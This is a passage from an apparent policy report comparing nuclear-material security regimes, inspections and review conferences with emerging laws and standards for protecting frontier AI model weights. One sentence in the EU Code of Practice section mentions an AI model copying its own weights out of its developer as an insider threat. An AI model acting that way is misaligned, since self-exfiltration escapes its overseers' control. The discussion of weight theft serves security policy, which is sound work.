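| Chemical weapons | Assurance that its rivals have given up the same weapons, and access to trade in controlled chemicals | Declared military and industrial sites, and in principle any suspected site | The state and the inspecting organisation for routine visits; all treaty members for an inspection that one of them has demanded |

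#### Safeguards

Safeguards were also controversial at first. When the United States and the Soviet Union proposed in 1967 that the NPT require inspection of non-weapon states, many governments, including important American allies, objected sharply. The United States then volunteered one of its own power plants for inspection to show that inspectors need not interfere with its operation. Bunn, who took part in the negotiations, believed the offer helped persuade the allies.

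Safeguards weaken the secrecy argument considerably. In non-weapon states, foreign inspectors already work inside plutonium stores. They know where the material is and how much there is, and they inevitably see the doors. The standard safeguards agreement forbids the Agency to pass what it learns to other governments, apart from limited information that goes to the Board. Bunn suggested that the Board consider asking the same inspectors to collect information on physical protection, and *Enforcing International Standards* proposed training them to check whether that protection was adequate.

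Safeguards inspectors check whether the plutonium is still there, which they can measure. They do not see the response plan or the government's assessment of possible attackers. Whether the guards could stop an armed gang is a matter of judgement, and judging it requires the information that governments most want to hide, such as the guards' radio procedures.

#### Aviation security

Aviation is the closest comparison, because its rules also protect against terrorists and criminals. Annex 17 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation covers hijacking and sabotage. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted it in 1974. The annex requires each government to have a national aviation security programme and to ensure that passengers and their cabin baggage are screened.

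ICAO avoided the "open-ended commitment" that had troubled the nuclear negotiators. Its governing council can change a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect unless most members object. Experts can therefore raise the level of protection without a new treaty. A state that cannot follow the new standard, or chooses not to, can opt out but must notify ICAO of the difference.

Annex 17 had no regular audits for 28 years, until ICAO introduced compulsory ones in 2002, after the September 11 hijackings. The auditors examine a government's rules and its own inspections, then visit an airport to see whether staff follow the rules. Only the government concerned receives the full report, because an attacker could use it to study airport screening. The audits leave threat assessment to each state, and the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft. Governments that wanted similar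 exclusions for nuclear security could have had them and still allowed audits.

Governments depend on each other's security more clearly in aviation than in the protection of nuclear material. Nearly every government has citizens who board planes at foreign airports, and it can restrict flights from an airport it does not trust, so poor airport security can cost a country money within weeks. A poorly protected nuclear vault costs its owner nothing until someone breaks in, and other governments have no comparable restriction to impose. The few countries that hold separated plutonium would also undergo most of the inspections, while other countries got much of the benefit. The five European governments that called a revision "inopportune" in 1999 all had significant stocks, which is probably no coincidence.

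#### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes furthest into military matters. Its members must declare their chemical weapons, destroy them and admit inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague. The inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, whose owners have trade secrets to protect. India, Pakistan, Russia and China all joined, so none of them can object in principle to international inspectors at a military site.

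The treaty protects secrets through *managed access*, which lets the host hide what is irrelevant to the inspectors' question. The host may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether a banned or controlled chemical is present. Inspectors may have to choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way. Bunn thought similar procedures could protect confidential details during visits to civilian nuclear sites, and suggested that the United States set an example by accepting such visits.

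The most intrusive provision went unused in the treaty's first 25 years. It lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site in another member's territory. The suspected state has no right to refuse, although three-quarters of the organisation's executive council can block the request. Routine inspections, however, have worked for decades at sites that are both commercially and militarily sensitive.

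Managed access works less well for guards than for chemicals. An inspector can confirm that a tank contains no nerve agent without learning what else the factory makes, but it is harder to confirm that a guard force is adequate without learning its size, weapons and response time. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also agreed to give up chemical weapons, so they had less to hide once they had destroyed them, whereas the nuclear-weapon states intend to keep their weapons, at least for now.

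### Which reasons survive

Military secrecy is the best-supported explanation for states' refusal, but only for military sites. Nothing in the three comparisons suggests that weapon states would let an international team review how they protect warheads they still plan to use. The closest example was Russia's acceptance of American help, which depended on there being no binding duties.

Secrecy is still a valid objection to inspecting civilian sites, but a narrower one, and the experts of 2001 ruled out far more than it required. Governments have good reason to withhold threat assessments and response plans, perhaps even from inspectors, but much less reason to hide whether they have a law, an independent regulator, a trained response force or a programme of realistic tests. An inspector could check for these under rules like those for aviation, with a confidential report to the state and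 a brief summary for other governments.

Threats and costs differ between states, which is a reason for flexible standards and financial aid but a weak argument against a common minimum. Sovereignty is the weakest argument on its own, because the same governments have accepted inspectors in chemical plants, auditors at airports and compulsory reports on reactor safety. Concern about sovereignty may still accurately describe how officials in interior and defence ministries feel about foreigners examining their guards.

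The fear of trade restrictions is harder to dismiss, because it depends on how suppliers would behave, and developing countries have some reason to distrust them. A treaty could promise that a state that passed inspection would not lose access to nuclear technology on security grounds. No draft from 1977 to 2005 offered this guarantee in return for inspection, so nobody knows how many of these governments would have accepted the deal.

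Inspection of physical protection offered the inspected state very little. This may have been the most important difference from safeguards and aviation audits, though governments rarely mentioned it. Safeguards brought trade and assurance about rivals, and aviation audits helped to keep air routes open. A country with a plutonium vault would have taken on costs, intrusion and the risk of an embarrassing report, mainly for the benefit of people in other countries. This explanation is also an inference, but it fits the behaviour of the governments with the most plutonium better than their stated principles do.

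## How non-binding recommendations gain force, and how well they work

Governments that would not accept INFCIRC/225 as a binding minimum in a treaty have often accepted it in other legal forms. Exporters can write it into supply agreements, governments can write it into national regulations, and regulators can turn those regulations into licence conditions.

Paragraph 4.35 of Revision 5 is a good example to trace through these stages. It recommends regular tests of the protection around nuclear material, including whether guards and response forces act in time. The operator and the response forces should cooperate fully in the tests, and serious deficiencies should be reported to the national authority. At many sites, the guards only have to hold off attackers until police or soldiers arrive, so the plan may fail in a real attack if the two forces have never practised together.

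### From recommendation to licence

A country that wants to buy highly enriched uranium from the United States for a research reactor first needs a nuclear cooperation agreement with the US government. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined all 27 such agreements then in force and found that all except three negotiated before 1978 require both partners to keep transferred material physically secure. US officials use the IAEA's recommendations to judge whether security is adequate, so a buyer that does not follow the recommendation for guards to train with the police is arguably breaking a binding promise.

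The United States, as the seller, has few ways to enforce that promise. Most of the agreements allow the two governments to consult about security, but none gives the United States a right to send someone to check. American law requires the agreements to let the United States demand material back from a non-weapon state that explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. That right does not cover poor security, and by 2011 the United States had never used it. Its main leverage is over future sales, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse an export licence if it considers the buyer's security inadequate.

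The buyer's own regulator has to turn the recommendation into a national rule, and the duty then comes from national law. According to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Case Lackner, 2025), INFCIRC/225 does not specify a style of regulation. A prescriptive regulator might require two joint exercises a year. One that sets required results might say that guards and police together must be able to stop a specified group of attackers, and let the operator decide how to prove it.

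A licence can then make the duty specific to one site, for example by requiring the reactor's operator to hold an exercise with the local police every spring and report the results within 30 days. The regulator can inspect the records, order corrections and, if national law allows, suspend the licence.

| Stage | What becomes of paragraph 4.35 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/225 | A recommendation to test guards and response forces | Nobody |
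| Supply agreement | Part of a general duty to keep material secure | The supplier, mainly by refusing further exports |
| National regulation | A duty on every operator concerned | The country's regulator and courts |
| Licence | A particular exercise at a particular site | The same regulator, which may also be able to suspend the licence |

Enforcement is strongest at the last two stages, where foreign governments have the least influence. This arrangement works well in a country with a capable, independent regulator, but where the regulator is weak, the site may not be doing what was legally promised to the supplier.

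Supply agreements also differ in which version of INFCIRC/225 they use. Some require the partners to follow all future revisions, as Case Lackner reports, while many others name one revision. A promise to follow future revisions resembles the "open-ended commitment" that some delegations refused in 1978. States may accept it more readily in a supply agreement because they get nuclear material or technology in return and can look for another seller if the terms become too strict. If the agreement names one revision, the buyer may still have to follow it long after its own regulator has adopted a newer one.

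### Assisted projects, exporters and the Security Council

The Agency has more power over projects it assists than the United States has over its customers. Because these projects must follow INFCIRC/225, the Agency's right to inspect them could extend to physical protection, though only for the project concerned. A country that buys its fuel elsewhere does not have to grant that right.

The Agency also helps states turn its advice into national law. By 2009, more than 100 member states had received help drafting nuclear legislation, according to Tonhauser. This help probably appeals to countries largely because they give up no authority to an outside body by asking for it.

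Exporting countries coordinate their export conditions in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of 48 governments. Its guidelines are not a treaty, but members apply them through their own export controls, which bind companies. The guidelines call for effective physical protection of exported nuclear items. According to the IAEA, INFCIRC/225 is used to judge that protection for certain material, equipment and technology. The guidelines leave protection to the importing government but ask the supplier and the buyer to agree on its level.

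When suppliers all set the same condition, a buyer has a harder time finding a less demanding seller, at least among the group's members. Bunn and Steinhausler suspected that the Russian and Chinese governments feared international inspection, but both governments belong to the group and have accepted guidelines that set security conditions for their customers.

In April 2004, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under its power to bind all United Nations members. The resolution requires every state to maintain "appropriate effective physical protection measures" for nuclear weapons and related materials. Unlike the Amendment, it does not exempt military material. Every Council member voted for it, including Brazil and Pakistan, which both defended national control in the talks on the Convention and the Amendment.

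Resolution 1540 applies to more states than any other instrument but is less detailed. It does not define "appropriate effective" or mention INFCIRC/225. A Security Council committee collects national reports and helps match states that want assistance with states that offer it, but it has no inspectors. A government could cite its compliance with INFCIRC/225 as evidence that it meets the resolution, or cite a much weaker standard of its own.

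### Pledges instead of a new treaty

Kenneth Luongo, a former adviser at the US Department of Energy, and other members of the Nuclear Security Governance Experts Group wanted to replace this patchwork with a *framework convention*. It would have put the general duties in one treaty and left the details to later agreements, as governments had done for climate change. This partly addresses the objection to open-ended commitments, because each state could decide whether to accept each later agreement. But a state could also join the framework and refuse every later agreement that would change how it guards plutonium. Governments did not open negotiations on such a convention.

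Leaders at the Nuclear Security Summits preferred pledges by groups of willing countries. The most ambitious pledge on oversight came at the 2014 summit in The Hague, where 35 of the 53 participating countries signed a joint statement on implementing the Agency's guidance. They promised to "meet the intent" of its security recommendations, assess their own performance, host peer reviews periodically and act on the results. The Agency published the statement as INFCIRC/869.

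The signatories included the United States, Britain, France, Israel and Japan. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa did not sign, but China and India joined around the time of the 2016 summit.

A government that promises to meet the "intent" of a document has a lot of room to decide what that requires, as do regulators who say they follow its "spirit". The promise to host reviews is easier to check, because outsiders can find out whether a country has received a mission, even if they cannot read the findings.

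Other groups of countries went beyond the Agency's recommendations. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) describes a pledge by more than 20 countries not to use highly enriched uranium in new civilian facilities, and to convert or close existing reactors that use it as soon as feasible. No version of INFCIRC/225 has advised states to reduce their stocks of weapons-usable material or the number of places that hold it. Two of the pledging countries, Nigeria and Poland, have since eliminated all their highly enriched uranium. The pledge may have helped, but American and IAEA programmes were also removing such material from research reactors, so it is hard to tell how much the pledge contributed.

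Neakrase (2025) writes in *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference* that high-level attention has declined since the summits ended in 2016. Governments could not agree on a declaration at the Agency's 2024 ministerial conference on nuclear security, but smaller groups agreed on two joint statements, one on security and nuclear energy and one on advanced nuclear technologies.

### Advisory missions

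IPPAS, the Agency's advisory service on physical protection, is the closest thing to an international inspection of a site's security. A government asks for a team of foreign experts, agrees with the Agency on what they will review, and receives confidential advice that it does not have to follow.

By February 2026 the Agency had carried out more than 100 IPPAS missions since 1996, more than half of them since it published Revision 5 in 2011. The periods before and after that publication are about equally long, so the pace has increased, but NTI's rounded figures do not show by how much. NTI also found that only a third of the countries with nuclear material or facilities had asked for a mission in the past five years. Some of the others may have hosted one earlier, and a country with a single small reactor needs fewer reviews than France.

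Governments that request missions probably differ from those that don't, since a government that expects an embarrassing report can choose not to invite one. Missions may therefore do more to improve security in willing countries than to find the worst sites.

Other countries learn little from a mission. The Agency keeps a database of good practices that the teams have observed, with the countries' names removed. A regulator in Chile could use it to copy a method for searching vehicles, but not to find out whether a neighbouring country searches vehicles at all. The Convention would allow a government to share more, since its parties must protect information they receive from one another in confidence under the treaty, but it does not require them to share it.

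### The 2022 review conference and the next one

The Amendment required its parties to meet five years after it entered into force to review its implementation and adequacy. Experts from more than 70 countries met twice in 2019 to prepare. According to the IAEA's *Report of the Meetings of the Preparatory Committee* (2022), the chairs of these meetings wrote that the review should not be considered "a peer review or an assessment of each Party". Most representatives also accepted that each state would decide for itself whether the treaty was adequate.

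Under the one binding reporting duty that already existed, parties must inform the Agency of the laws and regulations with which they carry out the treaty. By the end of January 2020, only 43 of the 123 parties to the Amendment, or about 35 per cent, had done so. A government can meet this duty by sending in documents that it already has. Some of the remaining parties may have had good laws and not submitted them, but the low figure shows that a legal obligation does not ensure compliance even when complying takes little effort.

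The information that governments did submit varied greatly in form and detail. Some representatives therefore thought it would help if parties voluntarily addressed a common list of issues, on the understanding that neither the Agency nor other parties would assess the answers. Even so, some warned against reporting as extensive as the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires. In 2001 the experts had ruled out international reports and peer review of physical protection, and that position had changed little by 2019.

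The conference took place in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022, and 106 of the treaty's 129 parties attended, according to *States Review Nuclear Security Treaty* (Davenport, 2022). They agreed that the treaty was adequate, encouraged all states to host advisory missions and asked for a second conference. Some also volunteered information. The United States, for instance, reported that it had inspected all its nuclear power plants for compliance with cybersecurity rules and announced that it was requesting an IPPAS mission.

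Case Lackner (2024) wrote that observers broadly considered the conference a success, largely because the parties had agreed on a final document. That standard does not measure how well any particular site is guarded. But the conference did bring most of the parties together to discuss their nuclear security for the first time under the Amendment.

The second conference is due to take place in Vienna in April 2027, according to the IAEA. Neakrase, who works on nuclear policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the dates as 5 to 9 April. She wants the parties to make such conferences permanent, as the NPT's members did with their own in 1995. At present, another conference takes place only if a majority asks for one. She also urges parties to submit their laws and to discuss problems as well as progress.

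She does not propose assessing each country, and writes that the review should not be "a formal reporting or assessment exercise". Since she advocates stronger nuclear security, this is a fair sign of how little oversight even supporters expect governments to accept. She also proposed reusing the old rules for 2027 to leave more time for substance. Preparations for 2022 had begun in late 2018, and much of the work went into procedure and who could attend. In August 2025 the Agency was still waiting for the parties to tell it to start preparing for 2027.

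### Revising INFCIRC/225

The Agency is also revising the recommendations, for the first time since 2011. Experts began reviewing Revision 5 in July 2019, and the guidance committee recommended a "limited revision" in late 2020. Under its August 2024 plan, the IAEA would finish a draft of Revision 6 by February 2027. Member states would comment from July to October 2027, and the Agency would publish the text in the second quarter of 2029, about ten years after the review began.

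Under the plan, the drafters should keep the structure and generally keep the level of detail. They should mostly add or edit individual sentences and paragraphs, on subjects such as computer security, insiders, new technology and emergencies like a pandemic. The new text will keep INFCIRC/225 in its title, which is useful for laws and agreements that refer to INFCIRC/225 "as revised".

Case Lackner supports a modest revision. Many regulators have built their rules on the existing text, so a large change would take longer to adopt, and some regulators might still be adopting it when the next revision came out. All member states must also agree to any change. The Harvard researcher Matthew Bunn (George Bunn's son) and his colleagues had suggested more extensive changes, based partly on the results of the four Nuclear Security Summits.

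NTI's paper of February 2026 addresses how specific the new text of INFCIRC/225 should be. It calls the document a "guidance standard", although the Agency keeps guidance and standards separate. NTI argues that regulators and visiting experts cannot use the text as a benchmark if it is too general, but that overly prescriptive text will not suit countries with different laws and threats and could hold back better methods. It proposes that INFCIRC/225 define the results that protection should achieve and the elements that every national system needs, while the lower documents in the series explain the methods.

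Its proposed revision of paragraph 4.35, for example, would recommend mock attacks based on credible information about threats, in which one team tries to defeat the site's defences. A unit independent of those who run the security system would manage the tests. A regulator could still choose how often to hold the tests and how large to make them, but an operator could no longer claim to follow the paragraph by just checking that the alarms work. This seems a reasonable balance, though it may be more detail than the Agency's plan allows.

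NTI is more cautious about setting a minimum threat. It wants every nuclear power plant, and every site with the most dangerous category of material, to be able to withstand at least a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders in more than one team, and cooperation between the two. Revision 4 set no such minimum, and NTI's proposal would fill much of that gap. But NTI puts the minimum in the Implementing Guides, one level below INFCIRC/225. Supply agreements and national laws usually cite INFCIRC/225, so a minimum in a lower document would be less likely to become binding.

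The second point is peer review, which NTI thinks a new revision should recommend. Its suggested wording is only that advisory missions "can provide States with valuable feedback", so a government could agree with it and never invite a mission.

### What American visits found

The best data on whether countries follow INFCIRC/225 come from visits by American officials to foreign sites that hold nuclear material from the United States. GAO reviewed the records of 55 visits made between 1994 and 2010.

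| Result | Visits | Share of all 55 |
|---|---|---|
| The site met IAEA guidelines | 27 | 49% |
| The site did not meet them | 21 | 38% |
| Unknown | 7 | 13% |

Most visits were to research reactors with highly enriched uranium, and officials gave priority to countries with enough material to require the strictest category of protection. Of the 48 visits with a known result, 44 per cent found security below the guidelines, which is a high failure rate for such sites. The result of the other visits was unknown because the team could not assess the site or the paperwork was missing.

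The figures are not a failure rate for all nuclear sites, or even for all those with American material. Officials chose where to go partly based on earlier findings of poor security, which would make the results look worse than average. They also needed the host's permission, and the results would look better if hosts were more willing to show their better sites, as they may have been. The figures count visits, so one site could appear more than once.

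The teams also fell short of the American goal of a visit every five years. GAO estimated that 21 countries had held material in the strictest category without being visited that often. Only two countries had received visits at that rate. Four years later, Exchange Monitor (2015) reported that GAO had also found that US teams had not visited 11 sites for at least two decades. These sites held 2,261 kilograms of unirradiated highly enriched uranium from the United States.

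Nearly all the cooperation agreements contained a binding promise of adequate security, so the visits are a poor test of what recommendations achieve by themselves. They are better evidence that a binding promise often fails when the other side has no right to check it. GAO compared the sites with the guidelines, not with similar sites outside any supply agreement, so these figures don't show how much worse security would have been without the promises.

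Some individual cases are more encouraging. At one site, an American team recommended fences, sensors between them, cameras and vehicle barriers, and the country acted on the advice. When GAO staff went there, they saw an armed guard outside the building and new fences under construction, though they could not go inside. The United States also used sales to gain access. Twice after 2000, an American team visited a partner's site after the partner applied for a transfer of highly enriched uranium.

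Elsewhere, a site used the guidelines' voluntary status as an excuse. When a team found many security problems at a research reactor in the early 2000s, the site's supervisor objected that physical security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation. Some other governments agreed to improvements only after American pressure and with American equipment or technical help.

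Money did not solve every problem either. In 2009 GAO visited five foreign research reactors that had received American security upgrades. It concluded that upgraded reactors generally met the guidelines, but found conditions that fell short at four of the five. At two of them, the guards had never held an emergency exercise with the outside response force. Paragraph 4.35 of the later Revision 5 is meant to prevent this. One of these two also had no formal plan for responding to an attempted theft of highly enriched uranium. Staff at another reactor did not search visitors before they entered restricted areas. These failures would have been cheap to fix, but the site's managers have to keep up exercises and searches themselves after a donor has paid for equipment such as fences.

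American energy officials preferred to judge success by the fact that nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign site since the 1970s. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a badly protected site can go decades without an attack. According to GAO, the site of the 1970s theft was still well below the guidelines in 1990.

Incidents may change behaviour faster than guidance does. In 2011, INFCIRC/225 included a warning about insiders. In 2014, the year Belgium signed INFCIRC/869, an insider sabotaged its Doel 4 power plant. Investigators never identified the culprit, but they learned that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium then expanded surveillance and required staff to work in twos or threes in more areas.

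### Whether non-binding documents attract more states

Tonhauser claimed that non-binding instruments sometimes do better than treaties, measured by how many states join them. He compared the Code of Conduct on radioactive sources with two treaties that had opened years earlier.

The Amendment is a fairer comparison, because governments adopted it in 2005 and it also started from zero. It took almost eleven years to reach about 100 parties, so the Code grew much faster, as one would expect of a pledge that needs no ratification. The difference later shrank, with the Amendment at 129 parties by March 2022 and the Code supported by just over 140 states. In December 2019, 123 states were party to the Amendment and another 37 belonged only to the original Convention, so about 160 states had a binding treaty duty on physical protection.

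The summit pledges are a further problem for Tonhauser's claim, because they were as non-binding as the Code but attracted far fewer states.

| Document | Binding? | What it asks of states | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Conduct on radioactive sources | No | Work towards following general guidance | Over 140 |
| Amendment to the Convention | Yes | Have an "appropriate" protection system, with no inspection | 129 by March 2022 |
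| Pledge on insiders | No | Set up programmes against insider threats | More than 30 |
| INFCIRC/869 | No | Meet the intent of the recommendations and host peer reviews | 35 at first |
| Pledge on highly enriched uranium | No | Avoid it in new civilian facilities and convert or close old ones | More than 20 |

States seem to care at least as much about what a document asks them to do as about whether it is binding. Many more states accepted a binding treaty that has no inspections than a pledge to host foreign reviewers. The comparison is rough, because the three pledges began among the countries invited to the summits, and a country that has never had highly enriched uranium has less reason to promise to give it up. But the Agency published all three pledges, and few other governments joined them afterwards, although they could have.

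## Existing rules on securing frontier AI weights

The legal duties to protect model weights fall on companies, whereas the Convention and its Amendment put duties on governments. The European Union and several American states now require developers of the most capable models to protect the weights, but a government breaks no comparable promise to other governments if it lets its AI companies protect them poorly.

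### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights pays only to run the model, which costs far less than training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). The thief also needs to know the model's internal layout, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

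Theft also removes the developer's control over how people use the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of the limits on what a model will do are in the weights. A thief could therefore remove those limits and distribute an unrestricted copy, which the developer could not monitor or switch off.

Counting a plutonium stockpile can reveal that some is missing, but a thief who copies AI weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Recovering a stolen copy also achieves little if the thief has made others.

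RAND lists amateur hackers, criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and intelligence agencies as possible thieves of frontier AI weights. It identified 38 ways to get at the weights, many of which have little to do with hacking, such as bribery, extortion, placing a spy among job candidates, and armed break-ins. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

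Most of RAND's analysis assumes that the thief is a foreign state or a private group. The report warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. Nuclear security also relies on the state, and it similarly does little to address theft by that state.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists. It sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also have everything in SL1 and SL2.

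| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access controls, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders and industrial spies | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
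| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL5 was not achievable when RAND published the report. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies, according to the report. Experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A legislator who wanted to make SL5 compulsory would therefore struggle to find agreement on what to require of companies.

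RAND intended the levels as guidance, not law. It described its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and meant them to inform a company's security team rather than overrule it. The lists have a weaker status than INFCIRC/225 because they were not negotiated by governments, as the Agency's recommendations are.

Other organisations have since built on this vocabulary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives a first set of detailed controls for the top level. Its developers worked with AI companies, government partners and security experts. They based the controls on NIST SP 800-53, the US government standards institute's catalogue of security controls, and began with measures that take years to arrange, such as special buildings and hardware. Although the document is called a standard, it creates no legal duty.

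*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the US government organise a national effort to reach that level. RAND itself has extended the framework to research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines five parallel levels for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND again calls the framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

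### The European Union's security duty

The strongest binding rule is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. It requires developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A model has systemic risk if it is so capable that it could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

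Article 55 does not mention weights, but an explanatory recital to the Act lists securing them as one way to provide the protection. Neither text defines "adequate" or names a security level, so companies have about as much room to interpret the word as governments have with "appropriate" in the Amendment. Unlike those governments, however, companies answer to an outside judge, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

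#### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary document whose safety and security chapter details how a developer can show that it meets the Act. Signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance, and developers that refuse to sign still have to comply. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate compliance to the Commission in some other way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but the Act still applies to any Meta model in this class on the European market.

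A signatory first chooses a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. Governments normally make this choice in nuclear security, but under the Code the company makes it, subject to a minimum. The goal must cover insiders and a hostile outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and a major hacking infrastructure. This minimum is more specific than anything in the Fundamentals or the Amendment.

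These are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 should stop, although the Code does not use RAND's levels. The Code covers foreign intelligence agencies only under "other expected threat actors", so a company that did not expect a state to attack it could leave them out. It would have a reason to, since RAND's lists of measures show that costs rise quickly above SL3. But the Code requires a company to consider what its models can do when it sets its security goal, so the Commission could object if the developer of a very dangerous model planned only for criminals.

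Under the measures listed in the Code, a signatory should keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit, check the backgrounds of staff who might gain access, and have specialists test the defences by attacking them. It should also guard against insider threats, which the Code defines to include an AI model that copies its own weights out of the company. A signatory may replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective. The Nuclear Security Series allows the same substitution for its "should" recommendations.

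A company could probably follow the list without reaching SL3, because the Code omits RAND's two independent layers of security, which are meant to keep the weights safe if one layer fails. The Code does include some measures that RAND puts at SL3, such as regular searches of data centres for unauthorised devices. It also includes one from SL4, hardware that protects the weights while a chip is using them, but only "as appropriate".

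#### Reports to the AI Office

Signatories must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The report must describe the security goal, all the security measures and how they meet it. It should also explain how far the measures match international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example. If someone steals the weights, or the company has good reason to suspect it, the company must make an initial report within five days.

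The European arrangement resembles a nuclear plant's reporting to its national regulator, except that many of the companies are American and the regulator is in Brussels. Companies submit their reports unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, and the public gets at most a summary without the sensitive details. This is close to the confidential reporting that might have addressed governments' fears about plutonium stores.

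The checks still rely mostly on documents. A signatory needs regular reviews by independent outside experts only if its own expertise is inadequate, and the Code does not provide for officials to inspect a data centre. The full report is due when the model goes on the market, by which time the company may have been using it internally for months. The commitment to secure the weights covers that earlier period too, but the AI Office would have less information about whether the company was meeting it.

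The commitment ends once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also does not cover a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for a rule against theft, since nobody needs to steal a weaker model when they can download a better one. It also makes the protection the Code requires depend partly on what other companies publish. If a Chinese laboratory published the weights of a very strong model, its European and American competitors could stop applying these measures to anything weaker.

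### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure the weights of unreleased models against unauthorised changes or transfers. The law does not set a level of protection, but if a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

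SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding, much as a supply agreement or licence does with INFCIRC/225. Under SB 53, though, each developer writes its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less. Publication discourages this to some extent, because customers, journalists and competitors can see when a promise is vague. But a company may redact details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, so outsiders will often see little more than a general description.

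The Californian law is weaker than the European Code on reporting stolen weights. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer need not report a theft under that definition if no one has been hurt. The Code's five-day reporting rule has no such condition.

Companies have some reason to meet both sets of rules with a single document. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a reference text for such frameworks that marks which parts come from the Code and which from SB 53. An example framework from METR requires security of at least RAND's SL3. If a large developer adopted that wording and published it under SB 53, California could enforce SL3, a level defined in a research report, against that developer.

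Two more state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian model and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois appears to go further on security. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers to adopt safeguards against theft of the weights, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. That is stronger than a duty to describe safeguards, but how much stronger will depend on what the state's officials and courts accept as enough.

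### Export controls on weights

The US briefly had a rule that covered weights directly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export regulation that required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to many countries. The regulation also set security conditions for some large data centres abroad. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the regulation, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

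China may now be moving towards controls of its own. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Ministry of Commerce has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of models that officials consider "world-leading". Alibaba had usually made the weights of its main Qwen model available for download, but it released the latest version without them.

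An export control restricts what the owner of the weights may send abroad, while a security rule requires the owner to protect them from theft. A company could obey an export ban and still lose its weights to a hacker. The two overlap when a government stops its companies from publishing their best models, because this creates secrets worth stealing. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them. If the Chinese draft becomes law, China will have more weights to protect and perhaps more interest in how well other countries protect theirs.

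### Company frameworks and the White House accord

Most leading Western developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them to. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares these frameworks with the European Code and lists documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Its table also includes the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but lists no framework for them.

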